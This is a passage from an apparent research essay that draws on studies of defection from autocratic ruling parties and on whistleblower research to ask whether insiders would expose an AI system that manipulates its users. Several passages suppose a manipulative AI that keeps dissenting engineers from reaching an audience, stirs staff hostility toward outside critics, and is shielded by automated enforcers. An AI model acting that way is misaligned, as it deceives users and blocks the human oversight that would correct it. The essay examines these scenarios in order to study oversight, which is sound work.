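Del Río measured how many insiders left a party, because recording only whether anyone had left would treat one departure the same as fifty. His 2022 study covers the careers of 15,013 legislators and ministers in twelve electoral autocracies.

In his theory, an insider has to guess whether other insiders would join him, or at least accept his protest, and whether voters would follow him. Strategic uncertainty makes both guesses difficult. An insider can still gain by defecting even if the regime survives, because a ruler who fears that discontent will spread may offer concessions to stop it.

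Del Río found more defections where a weak ruling party depended on many factions. A faction leader has a group of people whose loyalties he knows, and a weak party has fewer ways to keep him satisfied. Defections also increased in economic downturns, as Reuter and Gandhi had found, and when the government's control of the mass media weakened. Del Río argues that freer media help defectors coordinate with hostile voters.

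The finding on media is worrying for AI because a system that chose what people read, or answered their questions about the news, could keep a dissenting engineer from reaching an audience without punishing her. The study does not test this directly, since the governments it covers controlled newspapers and broadcasters, not private conversations with a chatbot.

Twelve regimes are also few for this kind of comparison. Records of thousands of careers show precisely who left, but party strength and media control differ mainly between governments, and there are only twelve of those to compare at any one time. Del Río has since collected yearly records on 35,562 politicians in 28 regimes, described in *A New Dataset for the Study of Political Elites in Electoral Autocracies*.

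Sinanoglu's *Elite Defection Under Polarization* studied 25 electoral autocracies from 1993 to 2023 and found that political polarisation made defection less likely. He combined the statistics with interviews of politicians in Turkey. He argues that insiders in a divided society fear intimidation and losing their social connections if they cross to the other side. He also argues that defection during crises is rarer than people commonly assume, and that many insiders stay through fiscal downturns and political instability.

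The same thing could happen at an AI company if its staff came to see outside critics as enemies. An engineer who spoke to a critic would then risk losing friends even if her pay was safe, so a manipulative AI would have a reason to encourage the hostility.

Hale and Colton's *Who Defects?* (2017) examines a "defection cascade" among ordinary supporters of United Russia between 2008 and 2012, using a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. These supporters had no ministries or contracts to lose, so their behaviour is a better guide to how users might abandon an AI than to how its engineers would.

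The timing does matter for the study of candidates, however, because nearly all of Reuter and Szakonyi's candidates ran for the second time between 2007 and 2016, and some may have been following voters who were already leaving. The two studies can't show whether voters or candidates left first. Hale and Colton followed only the public, and Reuter and Szakonyi's data record a defection only when the candidate registers for his next election, which might be years after he decided to leave.

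### Whether defections bring rulers down

In a footnote, Reuter and Gandhi report a separate analysis in which defections made a hegemonic party more likely to lose power. This result is only suggestive, because members also have good reason to leave a party that is about to lose. Reuter and Gandhi point out a similar problem with vote shares, since a defection can reduce the ruling party's vote and a falling vote can prompt a defection. In most of their analysis, they therefore used the party's vote at the previous election, which a later defection can't have changed.

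Reuter and Szakonyi compared more than 5,000 district races to see whether defections hurt United Russia. The party was 7 percentage points less likely to field a candidate after its previous one had defected. Replacements won about 4 points less of the vote than the party's candidates elsewhere. The party's chance of winning the seat was 11 points lower. Across 183 regional elections, each additional defector was associated with a drop of just over one point in the party's vote share.

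The paper warns against reading these numbers as proof of cause, since it also shows that defections have causes of their own. The district figures are more persuasive. A party that has lost a well-known local politician has to replace him, and the comparison allows for lasting differences between regions and for good and bad years nationally. But it doesn't allow for a slump in the party's popularity in one district, which could both drive the candidate away and lose the party the seat.

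Even if defections caused all of this damage, United Russia could absorb it, because the party won 72% of all regional seats between 2010 and 2016.

Statistical studies have also found little evidence that one wave of defections sets off the next. In a simple comparison of 102 regional elections, each defection before one election was associated with about a third of an additional defection before the next. The estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other differences between regions, though they suspect that a larger sample would show a clearer effect. Reuter and Gandhi likewise found little sign that a past defection changed a party's risk of another. But both tests compare elections years apart, so they would miss a cascade that lasted only a few weeks.

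*Elite Divisions, Party Origins, and Political Liberalization in Autocracies* (del Río and Higashijima, 2022) is the most direct attempt to separate cause from symptom. It examines whether divisions inside a ruling party lead to political liberalisation, meaning any movement toward democracy. Of 138 major splits, 40% preceded such a movement. That figure is hard to interpret alone because some regimes liberalise without a split.

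Insiders may rebel because a regime is already weak. To try to account for this, the researchers used panel matching, which pairs regimes whose ruling party had split with similar regimes whose party hadn't, and compared what happened next. Splits generally made liberalisation more likely. But where the ruling party had grown out of a revolution, an insurgency or an independence struggle, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Such parties tend to have loyal armies, and they were more willing to respond with open repression.

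According to *Why Some Elite Splits Fail to Trigger Democratization*, a summary of the version published in 2025, these origins significantly reduce the effect of a split. It adds that dictators with such parties reward the military as well as repress opponents. So a ruler can survive a split if the people who enforce his orders stay loyal, and automated enforcers might protect an AI in the same way.

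Matching can control only for what researchers can measure. Suppose a minister leaves because he has seen secret figures showing that the treasury is nearly empty. His regime may look like its matched partner in the data, so researchers would attribute its collapse to the split even though it would have collapsed anyway. Insiders often have such information, so the true effect of splits may be smaller than estimated. The study's measure of divisions also includes open dissent and organised factions, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of defection.

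How insiders leave also seems to matter. In *Economic crisis and democratization*, Del Río used records on more than 28,000 politicians in 18 electoral autocracies to test whether defections connect economic crises to democratisation. Crises improved the prospects of democracy when defections spread widely and the defectors coordinated with voters and with elites outside the ruling coalition. When insiders organised their departure together, autocrats seemed better able to stop it by buying people off or repressing them.

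This complicates the idea that defecting as a group is safer. Fifty engineers who planned a joint resignation would share the retaliation, but their employer could negotiate with them as one group and might have some warning. They would be harder to stop if they left one at a time, each after hearing about the previous resignation, as the threshold models describe.

Together, the studies suggest that insiders leave mainly when a ruler looks weak or stops paying them, and that their leaving weakens him further, especially if outsiders can use what they bring. There is much less evidence that insiders bring down a ruler who is prosperous and pays reliably. This weakens the case that insiders would stop a profitable manipulative AI.

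The comparison with ruling parties may be too pessimistic in one respect. A minister's defection mainly reveals what he thinks of the regime's prospects, and he has little reason to leave until those prospects are poor. An engineer could damage a healthy company by publishing proof of manipulation that its customers didn't know about. Her disclosure could cause the weakness that political defectors usually wait for, if she was willing to defect before others did.

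### Which findings could apply to an AI

The results on rewards and outside resources apply best to AI companies, though they predict that an engineer would quit more than that he or she would disclose anything. If one founder could overrule any written commitment, insiders would have the same kind of doubt that Reuter and Szakonyi found in Russia.

The corporate equivalent of sharing power with the opposition is less helpful. A company that gave its critics seats on a safety board might annoy the managers who had wanted those seats. But those managers would have the least interest in exposing manipulation, so their discontent would do the public little good.

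Several of the other predictors depend on elections. A personal following helps a politician because his supporters can vote for him, and an economic crisis helps him because it makes them want a change. An engineer may have thousands of admirers online, but they can't put her in charge of anything. The head of a government agency is closer to the political case, since she might run for office or join a party that wants to restrict the AI.

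Elections also set a deadline for choosing sides. A Russian deputy who wants another term has to register under some label by a known date, and everyone can see which one he chose. An engineer who suspects that her company's system is manipulating people has no such deadline. She can collect more evidence, wait for her next shares to vest and see whether a colleague speaks first, and so stay silent for years without ever deciding to.

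## Case histories: Mexico, Malaysia, Kenya and Hungary

The statistical studies count departures but contain little about what a ruler offered each defector, what the defector could prove or what happened to him afterwards. Four well-known cases supply some of that detail. They can't show how often defection works, because they are well known partly for how far the defectors got, and the ruling party eventually lost in all four countries.

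### Mexico: a weakened party that lasted twelve more years

Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas was the son of one of Mexico's most popular presidents and had been a senator and a state governor for the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). In 1986 he and Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, a former party chairman, organised a faction that opposed the government's austerity policies. They also wanted the party to open up the selection of its presidential candidate, whom the outgoing president traditionally chose. In October 1987 the president chose Carlos Salinas.

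Cárdenas then accepted the nomination of a small party that had usually backed the PRI's candidates, and other left-wing parties joined him. He gave up his future in the PRI, but its leaders had already shut his faction out of the succession, so he lost less than a serving minister would have.

Cárdenas's main contributions were his name and a reason for discontented PRI voters to think they could leave without betraying the party's past. He had no secret to reveal. Proof became important only on election night in July 1988, when the authorities announced that the computer system for the count had failed. The official result gave Salinas just over 50% and Cárdenas 31%. Few historians doubt there was fraud, but nobody can establish who really won, because Congress agreed in 1991 to burn the ballots. Four days before the vote, gunmen had killed Francisco Xavier Ovando, who was organising the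 Cárdenas campaign's monitoring of the count.

The PRI kept the presidency, but it won only 260 of the 500 seats in the lower house and could no longer amend the constitution alone. It recovered to about 61% of the vote in the 1991 midterm elections, after the government spent heavily on a new anti-poverty programme. It lost its majority in the lower house in 1997, when Cárdenas was elected to govern Mexico City. In 2000 it lost the presidency to Vicente Fox, whose conservative party had never been part of the PRI.

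Del Río Rodríguez counts the Mexican defections as crucial to the regime's fall, and they probably pushed the PRI into electoral reforms that later hurt it. But the regime fell twelve years after the defections, and the currency crisis of 1994–95 also did the party a lot of damage. An AI company that survived similar defections would have time to change its product, its staff and its public image.

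### Malaysia: how a ruler buys defectors back

In April 1987 Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah, Malaysia's trade minister, challenged Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad for the leadership of the ruling party, UMNO, and lost by 43 votes out of nearly 1,500. Mahathir purged Razaleigh's supporters from the cabinet. When a court declared UMNO unlawful the next year because of irregularities in its branches, Mahathir founded a successor party and decided who could join it. Razaleigh's group formed its own party, Semangat 46, named after 1946, the year UMNO was founded.

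The new party, Semangat 46, allied with the existing opposition for the 1990 election but won only eight of the 180 federal seats. The economy was growing at about 9% a year, so voters had little reason to want change. Late in the campaign, newspapers friendly to the government printed a photograph of Razaleigh in a traditional headdress whose pattern resembled a cross, and presented it as evidence that he had betrayed Muslim voters. The party won six seats in 1995, and the following year Razaleigh dissolved it and led its members back into UMNO.

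Some of them benefited from returning. Rais Yatim, the party's deputy leader, joined Mahathir's cabinet in 1999. Abdullah Badawi had backed Razaleigh in 1987 and lost his ministry for it, but he never joined Semangat 46. He became foreign minister in 1991 and prime minister in 2003. Razaleigh never returned to the cabinet. Three careers don't establish a rule, but they are consistent with a ruler giving the most to people who can still leave and the least to a leader who has nowhere left to go.

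Mahathir's method depended on waiting. In 1990 Razaleigh might have become prime minister, and a cabinet seat would have been a poor substitute. After two defeats his alternatives were much worse, so the same seat would have looked generous, and UMNO didn't have to offer it. The party's promises were also believable, because it had governed since independence and seemed likely to stay in power. Magaloni's theory predicts that this kind of party can keep ambitious people waiting for their turn.

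Buying defectors back failed when Mahathir himself defected. He had retired in 2003 after 22 years as prime minister, and he left UMNO in 2016 over the looting of a state investment fund, 1MDB. American prosecutors alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from the fund. Prime Minister Najib Razak had already dismissed his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, for whom the handling of the scandal had been a target of criticism. Mahathir and Muhyiddin founded a party and joined a coalition with opponents whom Mahathir had once persecuted. The coalition won 113 of 222 seats in May 2018, when many voters were also angry about a new sales tax and the cost of living.

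Najib probably had little to offer Mahathir, who was 92, had already held the highest office and wanted Najib out of it. Muhyiddin would have been easier to keep, but Najib had sacked him. In February 2020, less than two years after helping to defeat UMNO, Muhyiddin worked with it again, taking most of the new party out of the government and becoming prime minister with UMNO's support.

Mahathir brought voters who trusted him, but the most damaging documents about 1MDB came from Xavier Justo, a former employee of an oil company that had done business with the fund. Justo gave a large set of files to a journalist. He later spent eighteen months in a Thai prison after a court convicted him of trying to blackmail the company.

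A party can gain by winning back a politician who defected, because his supporters may return with him. Razaleigh took votes and organisers out of UMNO, and could bring many of them back when he returned. An engineer who publishes test records can't take them back, so rehiring her would do her company little good, except perhaps as a signal to her colleagues. A company that wanted to buy her silence would have to do it before she published.

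### Kenya: a broken promise from the new allies

Kenya's ruling party, KANU, won over Raila Odinga with high office but later lost his support. Odinga was an opposition leader whom President Daniel arap Moi's government had detained for years in the 1980s. He later brought his own party into partnership with KANU, became energy minister in 2001, and was KANU's secretary-general by the spring of 2002. Moi could not stand again, and Odinga hoped to succeed him, but Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta, the politically inexperienced son of the country's first president.

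In October 2002 Odinga resigned from both posts and left with several other senior figures. They joined the coalition of Mwai Kibaki, a former vice-president who had left KANU a decade earlier and had financial backing from business owners. A written agreement promised Odinga the new post of prime minister, which would require a constitutional change, and promised his group half the cabinet. As in Mexico, secrets played little part. Odinga brought a large and loyal following, especially among his own Luo community, to an electorate tired of corruption and a stagnant economy. Kibaki won 62% of the vote that December, and KANU left office for the first time since independence.

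Kibaki did not keep the promise. He made Odinga minister of roads, gave Odinga's group fewer posts than it expected and did not create the office of prime minister. In 2005 Odinga helped defeat the government's draft constitution in a referendum, and Kibaki dropped him from the cabinet. Odinga became prime minister in April 2008, but under a different agreement, which international mediators negotiated after a disputed election led to violence that killed more than 1,000 people.

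The commitment problem therefore applies to a defector's new allies as well as to the ruler he leaves. Once Kibaki had won, he needed Odinga much less, and no court would enforce a pact between politicians. Odinga's only real security was his ability to cause trouble later. In the inequality, an insider should discount O, the value of the outside job, as well as S.

An engineer who defects is safer in this respect if she has a signed contract with another firm. She is in Odinga's position if she relies on looser assurances, such as a politician's promise to protect her or a campaign group's promise to pay her legal bills until the case ends.

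### Hungary: what a mid-level insider knew

Péter Magyar was much less senior when he left. He had held middle-ranking posts in bodies controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, but never reached its leadership, according to El País' *Péter Magyar, el hombre que admiraba a Orbán y acabó con él*. His access came mostly from personal ties. He had been married to Judit Varga, justice minister from 2019 to 2023, and had been a close friend of Orbán's chief of staff since they were students.

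In February 2024 Hungarians learned that their president had pardoned a man who had helped cover up the sexual abuse of boys at a children's home. The president resigned, and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, left politics the same day. Within hours Magyar announced he was giving up his state posts. He then told the online channel Partizán in an interview that a few families owned half the country. Edwards reports in *Who is Péter Magyar, the candidate who ousted Hungary's Orbán?* that the interview eventually drew nearly three million views in a country of fewer than ten million people.

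His one piece of hard evidence was a recording. Telex's *Former Justice Minister's ex-husband releases recording he claims proof of high-level involvement* (2024) reports that he published it on 26 March 2024 and said he had made it at home in January 2023. In it, Varga, then still minister, discusses a bribery case involving her former state secretary. She says that the people around Antal Rogán, a powerful cabinet minister, had removed references to themselves from the case documents. According to the exchange Telex transcribed, they had also advised the prosecutors on what to take out, and the prosecutors had only partly complied.

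The recording had obvious weaknesses as evidence. Varga was describing what other people had done, and Magyar had recorded her without her knowledge. She responded that he had abused her during their marriage and that she had told him what he wanted to hear. He denied the abuse. According to the Hungarian news site 444's *Mostantól Rogán Antal is tudhatja, ki az a Tóni* (2024), prosecutors confirmed two days after the release that the "Tóni" in the wiretap transcripts was Rogán, as the press had suspected for more than two years. But they dropped their investigation of the recording that June. According to XpatLoop's *Prosecutors Drop Probe into Ex-Justice Minister's Leaked Private Conversation* (2024), the witnesses had all said they knew of no corruption case in which officials had failed in their duty.

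So the recording had almost no legal effect. Its political effect is harder to measure, because tens of thousands of people had attended Magyar's first rally eleven days before he released it.

Pro-government media attacked Magyar, publicising a leaked police report about a domestic argument in 2020. The authorities also tried to prosecute him, but by then he was a member of the European Parliament, and Hungary had to ask the Parliament to lift his immunity. It made three requests. One concerned an allegation that he had thrown someone's phone into the Danube (Telex, *EP votes to uphold immunity of Hungarian opposition leaders*, 2025). Another came from a defamation case that a private party had brought, according to the European Parliament, so the government was not behind every case. The Parliament, which had expressed concern about the independence of Hungarian justice, rejected all three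 requests in October 2025 (Zsiros and Genovese, *European Parliament rejects Hungary's request to lift MEP Magyar, Salis and Dobrev's immunities*, 2025), so his seat gave him legal protection as well as a platform.

Magyar's inside knowledge may have been most useful for defence. Péter Krekó, a political scientist whom Edwards interviewed, thought Magyar could pre-empt attacks because he knew how Orbán's system worked. In February 2026, for example, Magyar announced that Fidesz was planning to blackmail him with a secretly filmed video of him with a former girlfriend, and told the party to go ahead. No such video had appeared by the election.

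### Two captains with better evidence

The stronger disclosures came in the last weeks of the campaign, from people with no apparent political ambitions. In an interview published in late March 2026, Bence Szabó, a police captain who investigated online child abuse, described how a domestic intelligence agency had pressed his unit to search the homes of two men in July 2025. The two men worked on the computer systems of Magyar's party, Tisza. Telex's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up* (2026) reports that the police found no child pornography on their devices, but did find hundreds of screenshots of messages in which unknown people tried to recruit one of the men to help break into the party's systems.

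Szabó's superiors would not let the team pursue this, so several officers prepared the paperwork for a shadow investigation. He said he went to the press because he thought no authority would take the matter seriously. He admitted he had no direct evidence of who had run the recruitment, only indirect signs that pointed to the intelligence agency.

The government answered that the agency had been countering Ukrainian espionage. Documents obtained by the investigative outlet Átlátszó slightly complicate Szabó's account, since they indicate that counterintelligence had noticed one of the two men well before Tisza became a significant party. That earlier interest doesn't explain why anyone tried to recruit him against the party. Police searched Szabó's office and then his home until two in the morning. The police dismissed him, prosecutors charged him with misconduct, and his interview reached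 2.5 million views within about a week, according to DW's *Hungary's government accused of spying on opposition* (2026).

Szilveszter Pálinkás, an army captain who had been the face of a military recruitment campaign, gave an interview on worn-out equipment and a planned mission to Chad even though the defence minister had found out about it beforehand and summoned him. In Telex's *The Defense Minister made me three offers to stop me from speaking* (2026), Pálinkás says the minister offered him four years in New York, command of a military unit created for him, or work in films. The next day, the foreign service emailed him that he had been nominated for a post at Hungary's mission to the United Nations, which supports his account of the first offer.

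Both captains had already tried to leave. Szabó was working out his notice, and the army had refused Pálinkás's request for a discharge the previous summer. Neither had much of a career left to lose by defecting, so they mainly risked retaliation. The minister's offers, which included four years in New York, were an attempt to make staying worthwhile again. Pálinkás didn't mention that the minister might not be in office long enough to keep these promises. The election was eleven days away, and the government was behind in most independent polls.

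Pálinkás's former mentor, a brigadier general, was due to start such a posting within weeks and criticised him in the pro-government press. Pálinkás suspected that the general was protecting the job. That is a guess about the general's motives, but the inequality predicts this behaviour from someone with a reward still to come.

Pálinkás also said that more than a thousand soldiers had written to him, many with photographs of torn uniforms and mouldy buildings. Some offered to back him publicly if the ministry tried to refute him, and one who had worked on the Chad plans promised to come forward if the government officially denied the plans. These people had thresholds in Granovetter's sense, since they would speak only after someone else had. But sending a private message is much less risky than speaking publicly, so it is unclear how many would have kept their word.

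### How much did Magyar's past matter?

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026, with 53.2% of the list vote, and Fidesz won 52 seats with 38.6%. Hispán's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, gives these official final figures. Early reports gave Tisza 138 seats because officials had not yet counted the postal votes and those cast abroad or away from home. Some later accounts put its vote above 55%, a figure that comes from the constituency ballots or leaves out the postal vote.

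The size of the majority overstates Magyar's popularity. Hungary's electoral system, which Fidesz shaped while it was the largest party, favours whichever party is largest. It gave Magyar's party 71% of the seats for just over half of the votes.

Economic decline is the main rival explanation for the victory itself. Hispán lists stagnation, exceptionally high inflation and worsening public services among the causes of discontent. In Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a group of Hungarian civil society organisations argues that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that it had a majority, and that it collapsed once economic crises had shrunk that majority too much to hide the discontent. This argument resembles Kuran's account of 1989. If it is right, almost any credible challenger might have won. According to a speaker at the event summarised in Visegrad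 Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026), polling also suggested that voters cared most about domestic problems such as the cost of living and healthcare.

Corruption had been an issue for years without bringing Orbán down. It may have become more damaging because the pardon scandal contradicted Fidesz's claim to protect children, or because people were now poorer and resented others' wealth more. These two explanations are hard to separate from each other and from the effect of Magyar, who talked about both constantly.

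Organisation clearly helped Tisza. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an analysis by the pro-democracy group D-Hub, credits more than 2,500 local "Tisza Islands" and Magyar's visits to over 700 towns and villages. But polls showed about 15% of voters ready to support him in March 2024, when he had barely announced a party, and Tisza won nearly 30% in the European election that June. Most of the party's rise came before the local network, so the network can't explain it.

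The withdrawal of small parties mattered too. Only five parties put up national lists, the fewest since 1990, and several others had stood down to avoid splitting the opposition vote. Unity had not been enough in 2022, when six opposition parties backed one candidate and Fidesz still won 54% of the vote, but the comparison is rough because the worst of the inflation came after that election. The small parties also withdrew largely because Tisza had already taken their voters, so their departure was partly a result of Magyar's success.

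Magyar's past in Fidesz probably helped him with people who had once supported Orbán. *Breaking the Spell* points out that he never asked them to apologise and told them Fidesz had betrayed them. Enyedi's *Péter Magyar Defeated Orbán on Nationalist Ground* (2026) argues that he won by reclaiming the flag and other national symbols, which someone formed by Fidesz could do without awkwardness. But El País reports that only 11% of his supporters called themselves conservative, while 43% called themselves liberal and about a third chose the left or the greens. Most seem to have backed him despite his background.

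Fidesz also seems to have lost former supporters. Turnout rose from about 70% to nearly 80%. If everyone who voted for Fidesz in 2022 had done so again and every additional voter had chosen someone else, its share would have fallen from 54% to about 47%. It fell to 38.6%, which means many of its 2022 voters must have switched or stayed at home. The figures can't show whether they left because of Magyar or because of prices.

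Szabó recorded his interview late, when Tisza was already leading in the polls, so he can't have created that lead. He may have enlarged the majority. DW's *Hungary* (2026), published the day before the vote, suggested that the interview had caused perhaps the biggest shift in voter sentiment. Visegrad Insight noted that business figures were also distancing themselves from Fidesz by the spring. Like the politicians in the statistical studies, much of Hungary's elite turned away from the government after it had begun to look beatable. Magyar was unusual because he did so two years earlier.

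### What an AI's insiders would lack

All four countries had an election date, which gave defectors a moment when their support mattered most and let the public remove the government without proving anything in court. A manipulative AI would face no such date. The nearest equivalents are scheduled decisions that a disclosure could influence, such as a vote on a law or the renewal of a large government contract, and an AI company would usually know about these before its engineers did.

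The defectors could also work through political parties, and an engineer who broke with an AI company would have no equivalent. Cárdenas ran as the candidate of a small existing party, Magyar took one over, Odinga joined a coalition, and the Malaysians founded parties and then looked for allies.

Discontented voters might be the hardest of the three to replace. Malaysia had an election and an organised opposition in 1990, but Razaleigh still failed, most likely because incomes were rising and the press was hostile. Hungarians could judge their grocery bills and hospitals for themselves. People whom an AI has manipulated may be satisfied with it, so an engineer would have to create the discontent that already existed in Magyar's case.

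Her position would be closest to Szabó's. He had documents and a suspicion about who was responsible, and prosecutors were already treating him as a suspect. Voters could act on his account eighteen days later, before anyone had established who gave the orders. But she would probably have to convince a regulator or a judge, who would want to establish that first.

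## Whistleblower studies and the laws that cover AI staff

The closest counterparts of an engineer who wants to expose a manipulative AI are whistleblowers at banks, drug companies and government agencies. Research on them provides rough figures for what was only assumed in the inequality, such as how often employers retaliate and whether money persuades anyone to speak. It also helps us judge the laws that governments have written or proposed for AI staff. Most of these laws are meant to reduce retaliation, and none pays whistleblowers. The European Union bans some kinds of AI manipulation, and Texas has a narrower ban on AI systems intentionally aimed at inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime.

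### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. The typical whistleblower was in his mid-forties, well educated and fairly senior in an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. At least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed.

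| | Clear cases | If every unclear case counted |
|---|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | 87% | 100% |
| Had a grudge | 33% | 63% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% | 27% |
| Had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20% | 33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% | 67% |
| Suffered in their careers | 43% | 57% |
| Had feared retaliation | 43% | 83% |
| Had doubted that anyone would act | 40% | 83% |

The ranges come from gaps in the public record. Retaliation was clear in 17 of the 30 cases and uncertain in three, so the true number is between 17 and 20. The ranges don't account for sampling error, and another 30 cases might give quite different figures.

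The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and dismissal, and four people received death threats. But speaking out helped the careers of at least 17% and made little difference to those of roughly another quarter or more. An engineer who assumed that disclosure would certainly ruin her might therefore be setting K too high, although fame probably helped some of these people find new work.

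Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Most of those who worked for the organisation were still employed there when they first reported. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. This seems to contradict the idea that an engineer with no deadline could put off the decision for years, but the sample excludes anyone who never reported.

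The study's main flaw is that it covers only people who spoke up. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who kept quiet, but the information was too thin to publish separately. Suppose that 1,000 people in these organisations knew what was going on and 800 of them had moral qualms. If 26 of those 800 spoke up, along with four of the other 200, conscience would have been present in 87% of the whistleblowers, as in the study. But only about 3% of the people with qualms would have spoken up, compared with 2% of those without. The study can't rule out a difference this small.

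Fame also distorts the figures on anonymity, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to end up on lists of notable people. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. This matches the even chance of exposure in the earlier worked example, but four cases are far too few to confirm it.

The whistleblowers are least comparable to AI staff in how much they knew. At least 90% of them understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Someone who falsifies safety records knows he is doing it, and a close colleague may know too. An AI engineer might see only that a model's users change their minds unusually often, without knowing whether anyone intended it.

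### Starting from the fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided part of the selection problem in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by starting with frauds and then asking who had exposed them. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about 7%. Journalists, other regulators, investors and others exposed the rest.

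Employees exposed more frauds than the people whose job was to look for them, but still only about one in six. In most large frauds, some employees must have known or suspected something. The study includes only frauds that someone exposed, so the share of all frauds in which an employee spoke up is probably even lower.

Of the employees whom the researchers could name, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed after speaking out. This is higher than Beri and Baker's figure for retaliation, partly because it leaves out employees who stayed anonymous, and an employer can only punish someone it can identify.

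The study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can receive a share of the money recovered. Health-care employees often have a chance of such a reward because the government pays for much of American health care. Rewards are a plausible reason for the large gap, but health care may differ in other ways. For example, a nurse or billing clerk can see that a hospital is charging for treatment nobody received, while only a few people in an energy company's finance department may be able to see an accounting fraud there.

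If visibility matters as much as money, a reward for exposing manipulative AI would achieve less than the health-care figure suggests, because manipulation through millions of private conversations is more like the accounting fraud than the false bill.

### What money does to conscience

In 2010, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 drug-company whistleblowers who had taken part in successful lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Their payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but all of them said the money had not motivated them to sue. They cited integrity, justice, altruism and self-protection instead. Many thought the payment was small for the time and damage involved, and half reported health problems caused by stress.

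Both findings could be right. People who have received millions have good reason to stress their other motives, and may believe what they say. But a reward can also matter to someone who doesn't want it for herself, because a lawyer may take her case in return for a share. An engineer who earned too little to fund a five-year court case against an AI company might need the reward to pay for it. As in Beri and Baker's sample, everyone interviewed had blown the whistle, so the interviews can't show how many people decided that even $3 million wasn't enough.

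Experiments can separate these effects better, though their stakes are much lower. Wallmeier's 2023 review of them, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report. The results conflict on whether offering money crowds out moral motives, so that people who would have reported out of conscience become less likely to do so.

Feldman and Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) shows how crowding out might happen. They described misconduct at work to more than 2,000 employees and asked what they would do under different laws. The laws variously offered a reward for reporting, protected employees from retaliation, required them to report or punished their silence. In some cases, a reward made people less willing to report. The risk was greatest when they already thought the misconduct was seriously wrong and the reward was small. When the misconduct bothered them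 less, a large reward was more useful. But the employer was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by saying they would report.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment with real payments, in which participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the rules in a way that benefited the firm and harmed the public, and an employee could report it. Rewards considerably increased reporting and didn't substantially weaken people's concern for how others would judge them. The prospect of public judgement encouraged employees to report when the public was well aware of the harm, but discouraged them when it was less aware.

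This last result weakens the case for relying on conscience to expose a manipulative AI. The public may not know that the system has harmed it, and many users may like the system. An engineer who reported it would then expect hostility from the people she was trying to help. A reward could offset some of this if it was large enough not to seem insulting. The game can't show how large the reward would have to be for someone with several million dollars in company shares.

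### The largest test of rewards

The SEC has run a reward programme since 2012. It pays for original information, given voluntarily, that leads to a successful case with penalties and repayments of more than $1 million. The whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects. One person whose help advanced a case in fiscal 2025 received nothing, because nothing had been collected when the Commission issued its order.

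| Fiscal year | Tips | People paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million |

The figures for 2026 come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC paid one person for every 530 tips in 2024, but this ratio may understate a tip's chance of earning an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips to two people, who sent about 12,000 more the next year. Without them, the ratio for 2024 is closer to one in 230. Cases also take years, so most people paid in a given year reported in an earlier one.

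Rewards are very uneven. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million paid by that August. The headline is misleading, because the average award was higher than in 2025 unless those three are excluded. But the complaint behind it is reasonable, since more than half of the recipients had received less than $500,000, and an engineer who expected the average award would probably be disappointed.

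In fiscal 2025 the SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The Justice Department's separate programme excludes anyone involved in the crime, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). At least a fifth of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had been complicit. An engineer who trained a manipulative system before she understood its effects could receive a smaller SEC award or be excluded from the Justice Department's programme. Waiting to gather proof would also reduce her SEC award.

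Neither programme pays simply for exposing manipulation. An SEC award would require a breach of securities law. If a company assured investors that its chatbot didn't manipulate users but had tests showing that it did, an engineer could report the false assurance. The False Claims Act might also apply if the company had lied about the system to sell it to a government agency. If the company had said nothing about the system to investors or an agency, the engineer would probably have no claim to a reward, however many people the chatbot had manipulated.

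A reward programme attracts bad tips as well as good ones. Beri and Baker argue that this does little damage as long as few false reports succeed. If many did, they argue, companies would expect to be fined anyway and would have no reason to obey the law. Beri and Baker also cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to handle all its tips. An AI office might find tips even harder to sort, because many users sincerely believe a chatbot has manipulated them, and some will be right.

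### California: broad protection for reporting crimes, narrow protection for reporting danger

Most engineers at the companies that develop the most capable AI models work in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects nearly any employee who tells the government, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem, about something she reasonably believes breaks the law. It doesn't protect employees who warn about something dangerous but legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important gap for AI staff, because a company might not clearly break any law by releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

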